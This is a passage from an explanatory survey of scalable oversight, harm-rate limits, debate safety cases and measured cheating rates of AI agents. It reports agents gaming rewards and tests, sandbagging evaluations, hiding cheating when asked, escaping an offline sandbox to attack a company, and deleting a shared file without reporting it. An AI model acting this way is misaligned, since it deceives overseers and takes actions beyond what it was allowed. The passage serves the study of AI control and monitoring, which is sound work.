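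*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that evaluators judge a run by features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball, because people don't really assign probabilities to entire runs. In an early experiment, evaluators praised a hand that was merely in front of the ball. Designers who know that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball can attribute the praise to grasping. The feedback is no longer ambiguous if the evaluators' beliefs about their observations linearly span all the feature combinations that can occur.

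The designers' model can use different features from the evaluators' if it has no such ambiguity and can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the evaluators' true beliefs allow. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large AI models but have not tested this.

### Evaluation as part of the incentive

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, show how strong the incentive can be. They trained three small language models to answer questions, gave them access to a forbidden source of correct answers, and based the reward only on the final answer. The models' use of the source rose from below 1% to nearly 100%. But in a role-playing task, the same kind of training reduced the largest model's rate of deception from 69% to 31%.

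Their remedy adds a monitor, which reads the full record of each run and reports any deception, and a verifier, which checks the monitor's report. The verifier's score is +c for a correct exposure, 0 for a correct all-clear and −c for anything else. The monitor tries to maximise this score, and the agent loses reward in proportion to it. The agent is honest in every equilibrium if the verifier is perfect, some optimal policy is honest, and the expected penalty for each dishonest policy exceeds the extra evaluation error that the policy gains. For Unseen at b = 0, that extra error is 0.8 per round.

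The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's expected error is below c/2 for every possible report and the penalties remain large enough. Li and colleagues estimated their main verifier's error at 0.18c, but they based this on average error rates, and the theorem requires a worst-case bound. After training with the monitor, none of the three models used the forbidden source. The method still works only if the monitor has access to the whole run, so it helps with harm that evaluators don't look at but not harm that leaves no trace in the record.

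An agent can also behave differently in an evaluation when the result affects later decisions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models an agent that values being deployed and can perform below its ability in an evaluation but not above it. If the result does not affect later decisions, the agent performs at its full ability. The more the result affects those decisions, the stronger the agent's incentive to underperform. A recording rate measured in a trial without consequences may therefore change once the designers act on the records.

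In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) look for conditions under which the agent's incentives do not harm the human. In each round, the agent either acts alone or asks the human, and the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. Overman and Bayati assume a "potential game", in which one shared function tracks how each player's value changes when that player alone changes policy. Under this and a further assumption about the burden of asking, they prove that the human's value cannot fall when the agent gains by acting alone more often. An agent that switches from Safe to Unseen gains recorded value while the human loses true value, so this example violates their assumptions. To get the guarantee, designers have to include the human's losses in the agent's rewards, which is difficult if the losses leave no record.

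### The cost of assuming the worst

Worst-case treatment removes the advantage of Unseen, but it also rules out useful actions that are merely hard to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between a pile of gold and an outcome it can never see, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. A minimax-optimal agent always takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. Similarly, if Unseen were harmless, an agent that assumed the worst would earn 0.55 per round when it could safely earn 1.00.

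An agent under this rule benefits from making its behaviour visible. If it could have a harmless Unseen recorded by giving up 0.3 of its reward per round, it would do so and earn 0.70 instead of 0.55. This is a case of overjustification, since the agent gives up that reward only to prove that it did no harm.

In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) proves a version of the two-worlds argument in which the worlds have opposite outcomes, scored from 0 to 1. If the best policy in each world scores V, then in at least one world a learner that never verifies an outcome falls short of V by at least V − 1/2, with probability at least one half. When Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with a flawed reward model, accuracy fell from 82% to 32%, but verifying 5% of the answers raised it to 98%.

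Wang's certificates use a less severe criterion, minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best policy in each world. Suppose harm again reduces reward by four units, and Unseen is either always harmless or causes harm with probability 0.2 each time it is played. If Unseen is harmless, always playing Safe has a regret of 0.6 per round. Playing Unseen in 75% of rounds reduces the largest possible regret to 0.15 per round. But if Unseen is harmful, this policy has a true harm rate of 0.15, three times the limit. Minimax regret is suitable when harm can be traded off against reward, but it doesn't enforce a fixed limit on the harm rate.

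An agent can also use similar cases to infer what it can't see. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's robot saw its rewards in only one half of a room but learned to water plants correctly in both halves. When they put cacti in the other half, where the robot never saw the penalty for watering them, it watered them too.

They then tried a compromise between trusting such inferences and assuming the worst. They trained 500 reward models on the visible half and optimised the robot's policy for the worst few in each random sample of ten. The robot kept watering ordinary plants in the unmonitored half, but watered one type of unfamiliar plant only a fifth as often. However, in this test it had already seen the penalty for watering cacti in the monitored half.

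## When a low average rate of harm is enough

Designers who could see every harm and hold the average rate at α would still have to show that α is low enough. With α = 0.05, an agent may cause 500 harms in 10,000 rounds. That may be fine if each harm is a typo in a draft, but not if each is a wrong dose of a drug.

The argument from a low average to a claim of safety has four premises:

1. Each action does at most a fixed amount of damage, ρ.
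2. Damages add up, so many harmful actions together do no more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The designers correct the agent faster than the damage builds up.
4. The designers recognise harm when it occurs.

If V is the total excess of harms over the limit, the damage over T rounds is at most ρ(αT + V). In the running example, the caution controller keeps V at or below 11. With ρ = $10, the damage over 10,000 rounds is at most $5,110, so an operator who can bear a loss of $10,000 has a good case for relying on a limit on the average rate. If ρ is $1 million, the first harm exceeds what the operator can bear.

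### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument more precise in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters, because no small number of decisions can do much damage. His definition compares the system with an aligned one, one that does what its designers want. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition.

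Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system produces output y in round t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Christiano's target is a total utility within

O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned system would achieve. Here ρ is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, T is the number of decisions, and k is the latency, the number of rounds before training on a decision can affect later ones. The O hides a constant factor. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before a correction takes effect, and the bound is useful only if this is small compared with the total value at stake.

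Suppose a coding agent's worst patch costs $10 more than an aligned system's patch would, and the latency is 100 patches. With a constant of 1, the total loss over a million patches is at most $10 × 100 × √1,000,000 = $1 million, or $1 per patch. Over 100 million patches, the bound falls to $0.10 per patch. With a latency of 1,000, the bound for a million patches is $10 per patch, which is what the agent would lose by making the worst choice every time. The bound is informative only when the number of patches, T, exceeds the square of the latency, k.

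The proof replaces the aligned system's decisions with the real system's, one at a time. Let Wₜ be the expected utility if the real system makes the first t decisions and an aligned system makes the rest. The total loss is W₀ − W_T, which is the sum of the differences Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ. Each difference comes from changing a single decision, so it equals the expected gap in Uₜ between the aligned output and the real one, and is at most ρ. A system that learns to make these gaps small, one decision at a time, therefore makes the total loss small. If k = 1, standard online learning keeps the total loss to order ρ√T.

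That last step relies on stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the model a little to reduce its latest errors. Christiano notes that the √T bound needs a convex loss, which has no local dips where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses. He expects a similar bound to hold in practice if training can easily find the aligned model, but this is a judgement from experience, not a proof. The proof also assumes the values Uₜ are known, although some consequences of a decision appear only years later.

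### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developers train the agent through debates, in which one AI argues for an answer, another challenges it, and a simulated human judge determines the rewards. The case rests on four claims:

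1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a somewhat higher level, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim uses the online error bound. Debates evaluate every action during deployment, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the fourth claim in terms of lost utility, with a bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term comes from the errors that remain even in equilibrium, so it grows in proportion to T. With ε′ = 0.01, it adds $0.10 per patch in the coding example, however long the run.

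The fourth claim depends heavily on the deployment setting. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. A separate checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z bad actions in one run, more than the error rate allows. They also assume that the agent is not extremely superhuman and that separate runs can't coordinate, since bad actions could otherwise build up across runs.

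If a run has 1,000 actions and ε is 0.01, the agent takes 10 bad actions on average. If sabotage requires 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is below one in a million. But an agent that takes 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others has the same average. The error rate therefore has to stay low within each run, not just on average across runs.

Isolation can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The test was meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they sent each other over 70,000 messages through an unapproved bulletin board.

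Buhl and colleagues don't think their argument is strong with current techniques. One major gap is that developers don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some well-rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If a single action can cause a catastrophe, designers need to limit the total risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk per round has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe. To keep the total risk over those rounds at 1%, the risk per round has to be about 1 in a million.

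An agent can't learn to avoid such actions by trying them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Some definitions of regret don't capture the problem, because they compare the agent only with the best it could do from the state it has reached. Once the agent is in Hell, the low-reward state, all actions are equally bad, so it has no further regret.

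Both papers let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. In the 2024 algorithm, the agent learns to imitate the mentor, but asks again if the situation is too different from every one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. This relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. In words, advice for a similar situation is almost as safe as advice for the present one. The agent never observes μ, so the method works without a harm log, but it needs a mentor who is almost always safe.

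Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for advice can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has a risk of catastrophe of at most 0.00005. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds gets advice on at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Its average risk per round is only about 0.00001, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million rounds is roughly 1 in 80,000.

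The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For situations described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues then bound the extra risk compared with the mentor, and the number of questions, by

T^(−1/(2n+1)) and T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the extra risk is 0.01 and the agent asks in 10% of rounds. With n = 10, the figures are 0.52 and 72%, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

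The 2025 paper extends the method to Markov decision processes with irreversible transitions and no resets. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for infinitely many states. The regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so regret per round again shrinks very slowly when n is large.

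### Harms that grow or spread

A harm that looks small at first can become large before anyone corrects it. If a flaw does $10 of damage on the first day, and the damage grows by 10% a day as other projects copy the code, the damage reaches about $53,000 after 90 days. Christiano's definition can cover this case because Uₜ includes all later consequences, but ρ must be at least $53,000, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weaker.

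Harmful behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Cheating meant passing an automated check without doing the task properly. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Correcting one agent may therefore come too late to stop the others.

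Tolerating minor harm may lead to worse harm if training rewards the minor harm. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm. The model then also cheated much more often on tasks where cheating did serious harm.

In other cases the harm is small at every step, but nobody understands it. Christiano describes a world whose safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't tell what any of the steps were for. Frequent retraining doesn't help, because the harm never shows up in the training signal. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about research papers that mislead without containing false statements. They use the debates to judge each action as well as the final paper, which reduces the risk but may still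 miss harm that only emerges from many steps that look harmless.

### Costly rounds and fast changes

An average that counts every harm equally hides differences in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' reports of misbehaving AI agents. Of 3,607 reports, 40.7% involved no real damage and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. (An AI model assigned these ratings, and nobody verified the reports.)

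Suppose a mistake costs $10,000 in 100 of 10,000 rounds and $1 in the rest. An agent that makes 500 mistakes at random gets about five of the costly rounds wrong and loses about $50,000. If its 500 mistakes include all 100 costly rounds, it loses about $1 million at the same 5% error rate. This could happen because costly situations are rare in its training data, or because it chooses when to misbehave.

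Designers could instead measure harm in dollars, counting a $10,000 loss as a harm of 1. They would then need a much lower limit, since α = 0.05 would allow an average loss of $500 per round. A limit of 0.0005 would allow a total loss of $50,000 over 10,000 rounds, but the controller in the running example may exceed that by up to 11 full harms, or $110,000.

A separate limit on individual actions works better here. If a person has to approve the agent's action in each of the 100 costly rounds, and makes no mistakes, a 5% error rate in the other 9,900 costs only $495. The average then has to cover only the actions for which ρ is small, but it is hard to know which actions those are. In one test that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and reported nothing. A rule against deleting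 shared files without approval would have prevented this, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

Retraining can also be too slow for a changing environment. If a new kind of task arrives every 50 patches and the latency is 100, each correction arrives after its task has gone. When nothing learned from one task helps with the next, the agent may keep failing indefinitely. Christiano's bound excludes this case by assumption, since it compares the system with a model that training can find. The caution controller can still limit the harm by falling back on a safe action, because it reacts after every recorded harm and doesn't have to learn the new task, but the agent then gets little done. Asking a mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar has the same drawback, since the agent would ask constantly.

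### How often current agents cheat

None of these proofs establishes how often a particular agent misbehaves. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures this for 20 models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

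The middle column of the table gives some of the scores, from Gray Swan and Faisal. The last column shows how often the agent could act in the long run under a caution controller with a 5% limit, if it cheated at the measured rate whenever it acted. This assumes that the fallback is harmless and that all cheating is recorded.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Rounds in which the agent may act |
|---|---|---|
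| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 8% |

The controller would hold even Gemini 3.8 Flash to 5% by making it use the fallback 92% of the time. A guaranteed rate thus comes from the controller and its assumptions, unlike a measured rate, which estimates what a model does without a controller.

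That estimate is uncertain even for the same test. Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't show whether the model meets a 5% limit. With 125 independent runs, a score of 0.8% would mean one case of cheating. A model with a true rate of 3.7% would cheat once or not at all in about one of every twenty such tests.

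The rate also depends on the tasks, the instructions and how carefully someone checks for harm. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, while an earlier audit by other researchers found 3.4%. Strict warnings reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more.

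Asking agents whether they cheated is no substitute for an audit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable too, as Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, which plants opportunities to cheat and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them. This gives a reliable count of cheating through the planted opportunities, but an agent in real use will find others.

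A measured rate can become outdated as soon as conditions change. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so a test of isolated agents could miss most of the cheating. The caution controller's bound would still hold if the cheating rate jumped from 2% to 44%, as long as the log recorded every cheat.
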